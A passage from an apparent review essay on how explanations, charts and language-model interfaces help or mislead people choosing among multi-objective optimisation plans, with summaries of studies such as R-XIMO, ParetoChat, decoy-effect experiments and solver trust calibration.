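| Tasks | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Vehicle routes | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

Satisfaction rose too, but stayed low. After a full explanation it averaged between 2.5 and 2.9, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 after the apology.

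The apology had little effect, so the content of the explanations mattered. But the study did not measure whether people understood the solution better, because its one comprehension question was about the problem, for instance what the algorithm was meant to achieve. Every solution was optimal by the model's own measure, so participants never saw one they should have rejected. Explanations that reassured people regardless of the plan's quality would have produced the same ratings.

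Mixing in bad plans would show whether explanations help people understand the plans or only persuade them. If explanations reduce complaints about bad plans as much as complaints about good ones, they are only persuading people. Sukkerd and colleagues included routes that were wrong for the user, and explanations made people better at rejecting them. Their study is therefore better evidence of understanding, although participants were judging routes against invented priorities, not reacting to a personal loss.

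A person may also understand an explanation and still have grounds to object. Alice can accept that the total falls by 2 but object to a system that adds her units to Bob's. The explanation depends on accepting the objective, just as an explanation of Plan B depends on accepting that hospital access does not count.

In a second study, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their explanations with *counterfactual* ones, which describe how a person's inputs would have had to differ to produce the result they wanted. The participants were 40 computer science students and graduates. On the storage problem, the desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 after a contrastive explanation and to 3.81 after a counterfactual one. On the seating problem, it fell to about 2.6 with both, while satisfaction fell slightly from 3.23. With around 20 answers in each group, these results only weakly support the researchers'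 conclusion that contrastive explanations improve satisfaction more. The test problems in both studies had a single total to optimise, so nobody had to weigh one objective against another.

### Stating a hoped-for value for each objective

A council with no alternative plan to propose may still want to know how its own wishes led to the result. This question comes up with *reference-point methods*, in which decision-makers set a target, or aspiration, for each objective.

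Suppose the council hopes for a cost of £12m, a wait of 12 minutes and 6 kilotonnes of CO₂. No plan achieves all three. One common method measures how far each plan misses each aspiration, as a share of that objective's range on the Pareto front. It then selects the plan whose worst miss is smallest:

minimise maxᵢ (fᵢ(x) − zᵢ) / rangeᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the plan's value on objective i and zᵢ is the aspiration. A small extra term, omitted here, prevents the method from choosing a plan that could be improved on one objective without worsening another. The table includes the compromise Plan F (£14m, 13 minutes, 7 kilotonnes). A negative number means the plan is better than the aspiration.

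| Plan | Cost | Wait | CO₂ | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.80 | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The method selects F, which no set of weights could select. Ceyhan notes that suitable methods of this type can represent every undominated result if the solver is exact.

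Aspirations are easier to state than weights because they are in pounds and minutes. But a councillor who sees only Plan F and wants a wait below 13 minutes still has to guess what to change. Asking for a shorter wait may not be enough, because another aspiration may be keeping the wait long.

### Finding the aspiration that stands in the way

Misitano, Afsar and colleagues (2022) developed a method called R-XIMO in *Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization*. The user names an objective to improve, and the software uses *Shapley values* to identify the aspiration that most harms it. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. R-XIMO treats the aspirations as the players.

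Suppose the council wants a shorter wait. To keep the example small, its aspiration for waiting time stays fixed, and the software examines only its aspirations for cost and CO₂. The software replaces each of these two with typical values to see what the solver would have returned without that aspiration.

| Aspirations in use | Predicted wait (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 14 |
| Cost only | 17 |
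| CO₂ only | 12 |
| Both | 16 |

If the cost aspiration is added first, it raises the wait by 3 minutes, from 14 to 17. If it is added after the CO₂ aspiration, it raises the wait by 4 minutes, from 12 to 16. Its contribution is the average, +3.5 minutes. The CO₂ aspiration lowers the wait by 2 minutes if added first and by 1 if added second, so it contributes −1.5 minutes. The two contributions sum to 2 minutes, the whole difference between the baseline of 14 and the result of 16.

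The advice is therefore to ask for a shorter wait and relax the aspiration for cost, which Misitano and colleagues would call the *rival*. Relaxing the CO₂ aspiration instead would probably lengthen the wait, because in this case plans with low emissions also have short waits. The contributions depend on which typical values are used as the baseline, and R-XIMO takes these from an approximation of the Pareto front.

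R-XIMO presents its advice as text. Users always see the suggestion, such as improving one aspiration and impairing another, but see the reason only if they ask for it. The developers left out the Shapley values themselves because they feared that people would compare those numbers instead of the objectives. The advice also omits how far to relax the second aspiration, so users still have to experiment.

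Misitano and colleagues tested the suggestions without people. They started from random aspirations, chose an objective to improve and changed the aspirations in different ways. They used a river pollution problem with five objectives and a car safety problem with three. The table gives results for the formula above when each change was a fifth of the objective's range.

| Change | River: how often the objective improved | River: median gain | Car: how often the objective improved | Car: median gain |
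|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the chosen aspiration and relax the rival | 86.5% | 13.8% | 85.0% | 8.1% |
| Tighten the chosen aspiration and relax another | 75.1% | 4.8% | 83.2% | 7.6% |
| Tighten the chosen aspiration only | 81.5% | 4.8% | 81.5% | 5.9% |
| Relax the rival only | 71.9% | 2.0% | 66.3% | 1.2% |

Following the advice increased the size of the gains more than their likelihood. On the river problem, relaxing the right aspiration nearly tripled the median gain. On the car problem, the choice of which aspiration to relax made little difference, because with three objectives there are only two candidates. A town with three objectives might do almost as well by trial and error. The advice was also less reliable with another formula for turning aspirations into plans, improving the chosen objective in only 68.6% of the river trials.

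One real decision-maker, an expert in Finnish forest management, used R-XIMO twice to balance timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat, and found an acceptable plan after three reference points the first time and two the second. The expert liked the suggestions and believed they had saved some attempts, since the usual approach was to "randomly change things". But the expert did not read the explanations because "they were too long", and did not always understand why the software had singled out one objective over another, which the explanations were meant to clarify. The expert already knew this kind of method, so a newcomer might have struggled more.

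### Explaining the effect of weights

Many organisations already use weights and are unlikely to switch to aspirations. Mischek and Musliu, in *Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling*, adapted the same idea for an industrial laboratory. Its planners combine tests into jobs and assign staff, equipment and times to them. They have five objectives, including keeping the number of jobs low, finishing work on time and keeping projects short, and had been setting the weights from experience.

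An objective is easier to leave out when preferences are expressed as weights than when they are expressed as aspirations. The software sets the objective's weight to zero and picks the best schedule from a set it has already computed, so it needs no typical values to fill the gap. Five objectives have only 32 combinations, few enough for the software to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

The explanation appears as arrows below a parallel coordinates plot whose design follows PAVED. The planner selects an objective to reduce. An upward arrow under another objective means that that objective's weight is making the selected one worse, and a double arrow marks the strongest effect. The numbers appear when the planner points at an arrow.

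In simulated trials, raising the weight of the selected objective and lowering that of its rival improved the selected objective 39.4% of the time. This was the best of the five strategies tested, but far below R-XIMO's success rates. In many of the remaining trials the plan stayed the same, because a change in weights often leaves the same plan on top, as Plan B does in the bus example over a range of weights on cost. Someone who follows good advice and sees no change may reasonably conclude that the advice was wrong.

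Two of the laboratory's planners tried the tool. Although both used weighted models every day, they had to ask what the arrows meant. They then agreed that the arrows would help them adjust weights. Mischek and Musliu later added written suggestions. The planners also wanted to choose a schedule and have the software find weights that would make it the best. The software would find no such weights for a plan like F, which would be a good reason to stop using a weighted sum.

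### Rules that describe good plans

An engineer may care less about the weights than about what the good plans have in common. Misitano's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability* (2024), describes a method called XLEMOO that expresses these common features as rules about the decision variables.

XLEMOO begins with an evolutionary search guided by a reference point. After several generations it pauses and picks out the plans closest to the reference point, say the best 10%, and the 10% farthest away. A second program learns short rules that distinguish the two groups. XLEMOO then creates new plans that fit the rules for the closer group, adds them to the population and resumes the search. At the end, the user receives the best plans and a text description of each variable's range. For the town, this might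 read: "The plans closest to your aspirations run 5 to 7 buses an hour on route 1, and 60% to 80% of their buses are electric."

In Misitano's tests, pausing to learn rules improved the search, and pausing more often worked best. Readable rules therefore did not lower the quality of the plans, because the solver still generated and scored them.

However, the rules describe what the good plans share, which may not be what makes them good. A timetable can also fall within every range and still be poor if its values do not work well together. Misitano played the decision-maker in the demonstration, so no independent user has shown that the rules help. The test problems had only a few variables, and the description for a timetable with 200 would be too long for most councillors to finish.

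A set of rules can also be too large to serve as an explanation. In INFRINGER, another method in the thesis, people choose between pairs of plans and the software learns their preferences as a set of rules. One forest expert felt that it had captured those preferences well. But there were 27 rules, each with several numerical settings, and Misitano found no way to turn them into an explanation. In a later talk, *The Role and Potential of Explainability in Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, Misitano (2025) accepted that the method "did not work well in terms of explainability".

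### Rules that replace the solver

An organisation can also replace the solver's choices with a short rule, called an *interpretable surrogate*, which is usually written as text or drawn as a small tree diagram. The rule is the complete reason for each decision, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. However, a simple rule will sometimes choose a worse plan than the solver would.

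Suppose the town can run any of three timetables on a given day. The table shows an invented daily cost for each, in thousands of pounds.

| Type of day | Days in every 100 | Timetable 1 | Timetable 2 | Timetable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School day, dry | 50 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| School day, wet | 20 | 30 | 29 | 24 |
| Holiday | 30 | 22 | 14 | 20 |

If a solver picks the cheapest timetable for each day, the average cost is £19,000. The rule "Timetable 1 on school days, Timetable 2 in the holidays" costs £20,200 on average, or about 6% more. Running Timetable 3 all year is simpler still and costs £21,800, 15% more than the solver's choices.

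The whole loss from the two-part rule falls on wet school days, when the rule costs £30,000 instead of £24,000. A third condition, for rain, would remove the loss in this example. A real network has many more kinds of day, and each added condition brings the rule closer to being as hard to follow as the solver. With several objectives, a small average loss can also hide a large loss for one group, such as passengers waiting in the rain.

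The town could measure the loss in advance by applying the solver and the rule to the same past days. It would have more trouble predicting whether staff would follow the rule, since Tapestry's allocators were more willing to overrule a simple rule than a model they could not inspect.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

A language model can translate between people and a solver. OptiGuide, a 2023 system that Ceyhan describes, turns a "what if" question about a supply chain into code, runs the solver and puts the result into words. The method can be the same as in a contrastive explanation, but the user does not need to know how to write a constraint.

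Ceyhan's own system, ParetoChat, helps people search for a plan by typing requests. The language model chooses one of the solver's existing methods for combining objectives and sets its parameters, and the solver then looks for a plan. ParetoChat reports the plan's objective values in text and explains how it translated the request. The user can respond, refer back to an earlier plan or ask for a summary.

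The language model cannot add constraints or alter the solver, so it cannot propose a timetable that breaks the optimisation model's rules. For the same reason, a councillor could not use it to add a direct bus to the hospital.

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a second language model acting as the decision-maker. A hidden formula determined how much this simulated person valued each plan. ParetoChat examined fewer plans than established interactive methods, but the quality of its results was less consistent. More rounds of conversation improved the results.

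Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) ran a larger test in *Let's Have a Conversation*, using a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco. The task was to assign each of ten schools one of three start times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played principals, parents and others with an interest in the result. Each had a hidden formula for its preferences but spoke in everyday terms, for instance about children who struggle with early mornings.

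Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated users ended up with the best schedule for their preferences 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they had only one exchange, even though they tried to give all the relevant information at once. This fits what model builders told Lawless and colleagues about clients who notice a missing condition only when they see a proposed plan. However, the simulated users' preferences were fixed from the start, so the improvement shows that conversation helped to communicate preferences, but not that it would help real people work out what they want.

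### How conversations go wrong

A language model can misread a request and give a working solver the wrong problem. Suppose the council has Plan B and types, "Cut the wait, but don't spend much more." The language model raises the weight on waiting time to 0.6 and lowers the weight on cost to 0.3, leaving 0.1 for CO₂. Plan D now has the lowest score, at 0.30 against 0.32 for C. It cuts the wait by six minutes and costs £8m more. It would have been better to translate the request as minimising the wait with a spending limit of, say, £15m, which gives Plan C.

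Errors of this type also appeared when Ceyhan applied ParetoChat to past courier assignments at Just Eat Takeaway. The paper recommends showing users the parameters and letting them correct them. But many people could not tell whether a weight of 0.6 reflects what they meant, and ParetoChat was designed to remove that difficulty. They would be more likely to notice a cost of £20m.

Systems that let a language model write its own optimisation code can fail less visibly. The code may run without an error message but return a schedule for a slightly different problem, such as one that omits a condition the user mentioned. Drossman and colleagues call these "silent modeling errors". They also found that general-purpose chatbots sometimes listed possible schedules without using a solver and held inefficient conversations.

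Drossman and colleagues compared four designs, from a general chatbot to an assistant with instructions for school scheduling and a fixed set of tools. The specialised designs found better schedules in fewer exchanges. Their advantage shrank as the models improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and may be smaller still with the stronger models released since.

Missing information is another source of error. Ceyhan cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who test whether an assistant asks about business rules the user has not mentioned or silently assumes them. A wrong assumption is hard to catch afterwards because the resulting plan may look sensible.

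Software can check some of this. It can recalculate a plan's cost and waiting time, confirm that the plan meets every constraint in the optimisation model, and copy the figures in the answer directly from the solver. The user still has to notice if the optimisation model has missing or wrong constraints, or if the language model misunderstood the request, because software cannot check for these mistakes.

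The reasons in an answer need checking as well as the numbers. A language model could write that Plan B was chosen because it serves the hospital, even though none of the objectives measures hospital access. Every figure in the answer might be correct, and the solver's output would contain nothing to check that reason against. A safer design would have the software solve the problem again with the user's alternative and let the language model report only the differences between the two results.

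Developers also hope that clear language will make users more confident. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (2025), a case study of supply-chain planning, describes summaries adapted to different staff roles and argues that they increase confidence in decisions. Confidence is a poor measure of success, since the people who judged the robot's routes were just as sure of themselves when the route was wrong for them. The conversations that Ceyhan and Drossman and colleagues generated with simulated users show how often a language model can help to find a good plan, but they cannot show whether a councillor would understand why the plan was good or notice when it wasn't.

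## Do charts of trade-offs lead to better choices?

Researchers can check a simulated user's choice against the hidden formula that defines its preferences, but real people have no such formula. If one councillor picks Plan A because money is short and another picks Plan D because passengers are tired of waiting, both may have chosen well. A study of whether a chart improves decisions must therefore define improvement, and its findings can depend on that definition.

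### What counts as a good choice?

One definition of a better choice ignores preferences and measures how close the chosen plan is to the Pareto front. It catches clear mistakes, such as choosing E when C is better on all three objectives. But A, B, C and D are all on the front, so they all get full marks. A council that wanted the cheapest plan but chose the most expensive one because it misread the chart would also get full marks.

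Researchers can instead ask people for their preferences and measure how consistent their choices are with them, as Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018) did in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*. Suppose a councillor's answers give weights of 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for waiting time and 0.1 for CO₂. On a scale where higher is better, B scores 0.650 and C scores 0.605, so a councillor who chooses C gets 93% of the best available score.

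This works only if people know their preferences beforehand. Cibulski argues that they form them gradually while choosing. After seeing on the chart how much C would cut emissions, the councillor might decide that emissions matter more than they had thought. If their new weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, C is the best plan, but a measure that uses the old weights would count choosing it as a mistake. A chart that taught people nothing could therefore score higher than one that gave them good reasons to change their minds.

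The questions can also distort the weights. Someone who rates the importance of cost from 0 to 10 may well answer 9 whether the plans differ by £10m or by £10,000. A weight makes sense only for a particular range of values, which is why dropping Plan D made A beat B.

Some researchers avoid these problems by fixing the weights themselves, so that everyone has the same right answer. Participants must then find the plan that suits somebody else's priorities, which is a fair test only if they know those priorities. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a study of how to display uncertain forecasts, cites a warning that decision experiments can mislead when participants lack the information they need to choose rationally. The study therefore gave participants an explicit threshold for acting and clear incentives, and checked that they understood the task before it began.

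Time and effort are easier to measure than the quality of a choice, but a quick choice may be careless. A less common approach is to ask people again later. Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems*, collected evaluations straight after a laboratory task and again several weeks later. A delay gives the novelty of the software time to wear off. However, people may remember what they chose and defend it, and they do not have to live with the consequences of a laboratory exercise.

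### An interactive chart of a polluted lake

In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues used distance from the front to test whether people choose better when they can interact with a chart. The 142 participants, whose average age was about 22, decided how much waste a factory should discharge into a lake beside a town. More waste brings more economic benefit, but it lowers the water quality and makes the lake more likely to pass a tipping point into a worse state.

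Each person made nine decisions, which combined one, two or three objectives with one, two or three sliders. Each slider set the discharge for part of a 100-year period. In the interactive version, the chart changed as people moved the sliders. People using the static version had to work from pictures of six example plans and their results. Everyone had between one and five minutes per decision and earned $7 to $17, depending on how close their choices were to the front.

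The researchers generated random plans and compared each participant's plan with them. A participant's *Pareto score* is the share of random plans that are farther from the front than the participant's own, so a score of 0.8 means that 80% of them are farther away. The table leaves out the decisions with one slider because, when there are several objectives, every setting of a single slider is on the front by definition.

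| Objectives | Sliders | Interactive chart | Static pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

People did better with the interactive chart in three of the four decisions that showed a significant difference. But two of those three had only one objective, so they involved no trade-off, and their statistical evidence is the weakest. When people had to balance several objectives, interaction clearly helped in one decision and clearly hurt in another.

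The scores for three objectives are low. People who could move two sliders and watch the chart respond did slightly worse than if they had picked plans at random, which would score 0.5 on average. The score may exaggerate how bad their choices were, because it compares them with other plans and ignores how far they were from the front. Participants earned $16 on average, close to the maximum, which suggests that most choices over the whole experiment were fairly near the front.

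Oprean and colleagues suggest two reasons why the static pictures did better in that decision. People who could not experiment may have had to think harder about how the system worked, while the others could move the sliders more or less at random until something looked acceptable. Or people with the static pictures may have recognised a good example and copied it. The experiment does not distinguish between them. In the most complex decision, with three objectives and three sliders, interaction made no clear difference, and the researchers suspect that charts of this kind are not enough beyond some level of complexity.

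Interaction also changed which trade-off people preferred. With two objectives, people with the interactive chart mostly chose similar plans and favoured water quality more often, while the others' choices varied more. The researchers suggest that moving the sliders helped people discover the lake's tipping point. If so, people learned something important from the chart, but the Pareto score doesn't measure it, because any plan on the front gets the top score whichever objective it favours.

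The experiment also varied the labels. Half of the participants read about a lake, a factory and a town, while the rest saw the same problem with objectives called A, B and C. On average, the lake group correctly answered 59% of questions about how the system worked, compared with 28% for the others. Some of that gap may reflect common sense, since most people know that waste harms a lake. Oprean and colleagues conclude that context improves decisions, but the lake group had lower Pareto scores in the two decisions where the difference was significant (0.78 against 0.92, and 0.82 against 0.93).

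Both of those decisions had economic benefit as their only objective. People who knew they were polluting a lake may have held back even though the task gave them no reason to. That restraint would count as an error in the score, as would a councillor's choice of Plan E for its direct bus to the hospital.

### Comparing one chart with another

Other experiments keep the decision the same and change the type of chart. *An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection* (Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues, 2011) compared parallel coordinates with heat maps. Participants chose a portfolio, a set of items selected together, such as the projects an organisation will fund. Those who used parallel coordinates found the method easier, felt that it took less effort and reported less conflict over the decision. They did not finish significantly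 faster, but they explored the available portfolios more widely.

Exploring more widely could lead to a better choice or only to more clicking. In their later experiment with three displays, Gettinger and colleagues again found that the display considerably affected how people searched, but it did not appear to affect how consistent their evaluations were over the following weeks. People's opinions of the displays also did not fully match the objective measures, so a chart that people find helpful may not be the one that helps them most.

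Dimara and colleagues compared parallel coordinates, scatterplot matrices and tables. They first gave people simple reading tasks to make sure everyone understood the charts, then asked them to choose holiday packages. The three displays were comparable on most measures, including agreement with stated preferences. Tables had a slight advantage, mainly because people decided faster with them. The researchers suggest using time as a tie-breaker when displays lead to equally accurate choices.

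A result like this can mean that the charts are equally good or that the measure is too crude to separate them. *Evaluating Visual Decision Support* reports a preregistered study of this question with 548 participants. One group repeated an earlier comparison between parallel coordinates and tables, with many more people. The result was again inconclusive, with similar performance for both. Two other groups could express their preferences in more detail, which may have made the measure more sensitive to differences. The questionnaire may therefore explain part of the apparent tie between charts. Still, a sample of this size would probably have revealed a large advantage for either display on this task, even with a crude measure.

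In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) tested scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts with different numbers of options and objectives. They measured accuracy by scoring and ranking the options people chose against the alternatives. No chart had a strong advantage in accuracy, although people were faster with heat maps.

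They also found signs of a limit on how many objectives people took into account. Past some point, adding an axis makes a chart more complete, but people leave some of the objectives out of their decision. A council shown ten objectives may base its choice on only a few of them, without anyone else in the room knowing which.

The evidence that complexity made people less accurate was mixed. Another version of the abstract for *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* states more definitely that accuracy improved when people saw fewer options and considered fewer objectives. That is a reason to shorten the list of plans, but a weaker reason to shorten the list of objectives, because the objectives removed may still matter to passengers.

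In an older experiment, people did make better financial decisions with a visual tool than with a table of the same information. The tool, *FinVis* (2009), helps people without financial training choose a portfolio of investments, and its developers ran the experiment. They meant it to help people understand correlation, the tendency of investments to rise and fall together, which makes spreading money among them less of a protection. Few people can see correlation in a column of figures. A holiday's price and distance from the beach are much easier to read from a table, which may be why charts added so little in the experiment by Dimara and colleagues. If so, a chart should help a council most when it shows a relationship that would otherwise require calculation, such as how steeply costs rise as waits get shorter.

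### When people can see what the plan looks like

Some plans have a physical form, and designers often assume that people will judge them better if they can see it. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'Est pas un Drone*, tested this assumption with 156 students, of whom 29 flew drones as a hobby and 127 were taking an engineering design course. The students chose among AI-designed drones for jobs such as monitoring wildfires, with two options for one job, eight for another and 16 for a third. For each job they saw the drones as interactive 3D images, as tables of performance figures with radar charts, or as both.

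The researchers defined the best drone with TOPSIS, a method that ranks options by how close they are to an ideal option and how far they are from a worst one. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and total cost. Students found this drone most often when they had only the numbers. Adding the images made both groups less accurate, although the hobbyists' drop was not significant with 16 options.

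When choosing between two drones from the numbers alone, almost everyone picked the one that scored better. That drone had an unusual shape, and 55 of the 155 people who had chosen it switched to the more conventional one when they could also see the images. One student preferred the strange design because it "outperforms B in every metric". In another problem, a student agreed that a strange-looking drone had the best statistics but did not think it "would actually work in real life".

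The second student may have been right. Xu and colleagues accept that their simulator leaves out some real conditions, and that people may have learned something from the images that was not in the figures, such as how easy a drone would be to repair. The researchers calculated the right answer from performance figures like those in the tables, so the measure favoured people who relied on the figures. The choice of weights was also debatable. Lift counted roughly twice, because effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight.

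The experiment is good evidence that pictures push people towards familiar-looking designs, as Guckert and colleagues predicted for delivery routes, but weaker evidence that this makes their choices worse. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the numbers before the images, which would at least let designers notice if a drone's appearance had changed their minds.

Students also did worse when they had more options. Almost all of them found the best-scoring drone out of two, but only 66 of the 156 (42%) found it when they had 16 drones and only the numbers to go on. Much of this drop was to be expected, because guessing would be right half the time with two options and only 6% of the time with 16. The jobs also had different requirements, which may explain part of it. Still, most students missed the best-scoring drone among 16, and a typical solver produces far more options than that.

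### What the eye notices first

People notice visually *salient* things, which differ from their surroundings in colour or size, whether or not they matter to the decision. In the eye-tracking study *Qualitatively Coherent Representation Makes Decision-Making Easier with Binary-Colored Multi-Attribute Tables*, people chose from tables whose cells were black or white. They found it easier to choose when each colour had a consistent meaning, and easiest when black, the more noticeable colour, marked the better values. With black marking the better values, they concentrated on the black cells. When white marked the better values, they looked at both colours equally.

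An easier choice may not be better, because someone who looks mainly at a plan's strengths can overlook a serious weakness. In the heat map of the bus plans, dark cells mark the worst values, and Plan D has one, for its £20m cost. If the town's analyst reversed the shading, D would have two dark cells, for its short wait and low emissions, and a pale one for its cost. A council that glanced at the two versions might form different opinions of D from the same numbers.

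Neither way of shading the chart is neutral, so the analyst has to decide which mistake would be worse. Dark cells for bad values suit a council that needs to rule plans out, while dark cells for good values might suit one that has already agreed every remaining plan is affordable. Showing the council both versions would reveal whether its preference depends on the shading.

### Options that nobody chooses

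A display can also influence a choice by including an option that hardly anyone wants. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example from magazine subscriptions. When people had two options, 32 out of 100 chose a print and web subscription for $125. When the list also included a print-only subscription at the same price, 84 out of 100 chose print and web. The print-only option was clearly worse, but it made print and web look like a bargain.

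Psychologists call such an option a *decoy*. It is worse than one other option, the *target*, but not clearly worse than the rest. Plan E could act as a decoy for Plan C, the only plan that dominates it. A council that cannot decide between B and C might favour C because E is on the chart, although E changes nothing about either plan.

One explanation is that people look for a choice they can easily justify. "C beats E on everything" sounds like a reason to choose C, even though it is no reason to prefer C to B. If so, decoys could sway officials who have to defend their decisions especially strongly, but the experiments with shoppers did not test that.

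Jeong and colleagues tested whether charts could weaken the effect. They analysed the choices of about 469 online workers in four situations: a magazine subscription, a video streaming service, coffee gift cards and a phone data plan. Each option had a price and a quantity, such as the number of issues per year. Some people chose between two options, while others also saw a decoy. Each person saw the options in only one form: a table, one of two kinds of bar chart, a scatterplot or a parallel coordinates plot.

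Participants chose the target 53.8% of the time without a decoy and 64.8% of the time with one, excluding the few people who chose the decoy itself. The effect was significant with tables, scatterplots and parallel coordinates, but not with either kind of bar chart. Many participants said they compared unit prices, and some used the bars as a kind of ruler to do so. Scatterplots were less popular, and one person said they "pretty much ignored the diagram".

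The evidence that bar charts prevent the decoy effect is weaker than Jeong and colleagues conclude. Each combination of chart and options had only about 43 to 52 people, and with one of the bar charts the choices still leaned towards the target (p = 0.077). An effect that is significant with tables but not quite significant with bars may be nearly the same size in both. The study does show that scatterplots and parallel coordinates, two standard ways of drawing a Pareto front, do not prevent the effect.

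People's average confidence in their choices was between 5.8 and 6.0 out of 7 with every display, and they believed they could read whichever chart they had. Their usual decision-making style, such as rational or intuitive, did not predict how much the decoy affected them. A councillor who feels sure of a choice and prides themselves on careful reasoning therefore has little protection against a decoy. Strong preferences may help more. The decoy had no significant effect on the choice of phone plan, perhaps because many people already knew how much data they wanted.

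Interactive charts might also help. Jeong and colleagues describe earlier work led by Dimara in which letting people remove dominated points from a scatterplot reduced the effect in choices among about ten options. Solvers usually remove dominated plans anyway, but an option can act as a decoy without being dominated. When analysts prune a long Pareto front to a handful of representative plans, the plans they keep could therefore affect which of two favourites a council prefers. Showing a council its two favourites on their own before the final vote would be a simple check.

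### Which benefits recur?

No type of chart has consistently led to better choices across experiments. Differences in speed are more common and seem to favour familiar grids, with tables faster in one comparison and heat maps in another. The most consistent finding is that displays change how people search and how the task feels to them.

Making people feel better about a display is a limited benefit. In *Understanding the Role of User Interface for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, Hong, Kocielnik and colleagues asked 117 online workers to choose a travel destination using different controls for weighting their objectives. People set each weight separately, divided 100% among the objectives, or compared the objectives two at a time, which takes ten controls for five objectives. Everyone used both ordinary controls, such as sliders, and a two-dimensional picture, such as a pie chart with movable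 slices. The pictures improved several of their attitudes to the task.

A pie chart helps a council because enlarging the slice for waiting time visibly shrinks the slice for cost or emissions. But improved attitudes are not evidence that people chose better destinations.

### Are the participants like real decision-makers?

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online workers choosing holidays, drones or magazine subscriptions, often for a few dollars. *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design* (2025) sorts decisions by their complexity, the competence of the person deciding and how critical the outcome is, and finds that research covers the eight combinations unevenly. A director redesigning a bus network is highly competent and faces a complex, critical decision, while someone choosing a coffee gift card online is at the opposite end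 of at least two of these three scales.

These differences could change the results in either direction. A bus director knows what a 14-minute wait means to passengers and has more than five minutes to decide. The director may depend less on how the chart looks, and firm preferences might weaken the pull of a decoy. But many directors have never seen a parallel coordinates plot. Dy and colleagues found that frequent chart users did better and suggest that training could help. However, people who are good with numbers may use charts more often, in which case training would help less than the comparison implies.

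High stakes give people a reason to look at a chart more carefully, but also a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, so they would not make every display work better. Researchers could test this by giving working planners a decision from their own field, with some plans that are clearly worse and some relevant facts missing from the chart. They could then see who rejects the bad plans and who notices the missing facts, without having to decide whose priorities are right.

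Responsibility for a decision in an organisation is also usually shared. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (2025) describes chains of decision-makers in which those at the start pass their choices and evidence to others, partly to persuade them. A transport officer might explore 200 timetables with parallel coordinates, select four and present them to the council in a bar chart. The officer needs a display that reveals unexpected timetables, while the council needs one that makes it easy to question the officer's selection. Participants in the lake, drone and subscription experiments each chose alone, so the results cannot show whether a chart that helped the officer would also help the council or only make the officer's favourite harder to refuse.

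## Do feedback, interaction and explanation make trust match the model's quality?

Experiments on charts mostly measure which plan people choose, not whether they trust a solver as much as it deserves. To test that, researchers give participants solvers they know to differ in quality, without revealing which is better, and ask how much they trust each one. If a display improves calibration, participants' trust should match the difference in quality more closely when they use it.

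Suppose people rate their trust in two solvers from 1 to 7, with these invented results.

| Display | Trust in good solver | Trust in poor solver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Display 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Display 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Both displays raise trust in the good solver by one point, so both would look successful in a study that tested only that solver. But Display 1 raises trust in the poor solver by more, which leaves people less able to tell the two solvers apart. Display 2 makes the difference between them clearer, although average trust stays at 4.

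A test like this can show whether trust rises and falls with quality, but not whether any one rating is too high, because there is no correct trust score out of seven for a solver whose plans are 30% worse than they could be.

Liu and colleagues used this design in two studies at Monash University. They knew of no earlier controlled experiments on how the design of an optimisation system affects trust. Previous studies of interactive optimisation had measured the quality of the plans and the time people took to find them.

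### Progress charts that made a poor solver look good

In both studies, a company sends electricians to customers. Every electrician starts and finishes at the same depot, each job takes a fixed time, and each customer is available only during a certain period. The aim is to minimise the total distance. The researchers prepared the routes beforehand by running a real solver for up to 30 minutes on each problem. The "good solver" that participants saw returned the best routes from this search, and the "poor solver" returned routes about 30% longer.

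The first study had 28 participants. Half counted as experts because they were at least somewhat familiar with optimisation or had come across routing problems before. Everyone judged both solvers, each with and without feedback on its progress. For each combination, they saw routes for four problems, the hardest of which had 15 customers and four electricians. They rated the routes, then rated the solver on trust and six related qualities, such as dependability.

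Participants always had a map, a timetable and the total distance. With feedback, they also saw an animation of each improved set of routes as the solver found it, and a line chart of the falling distance.

Seeing the solvers' progress significantly raised trust in the poor solver but not in the good one. When both solvers showed their progress, 13 of the 28 people trusted the poor solver more than the good one, compared with 5 when neither did. Six of those 13 were experts. Trust in the good solver may already have been too close to the top of the scale to rise much, but that doesn't explain why trust in the poor solver rose.

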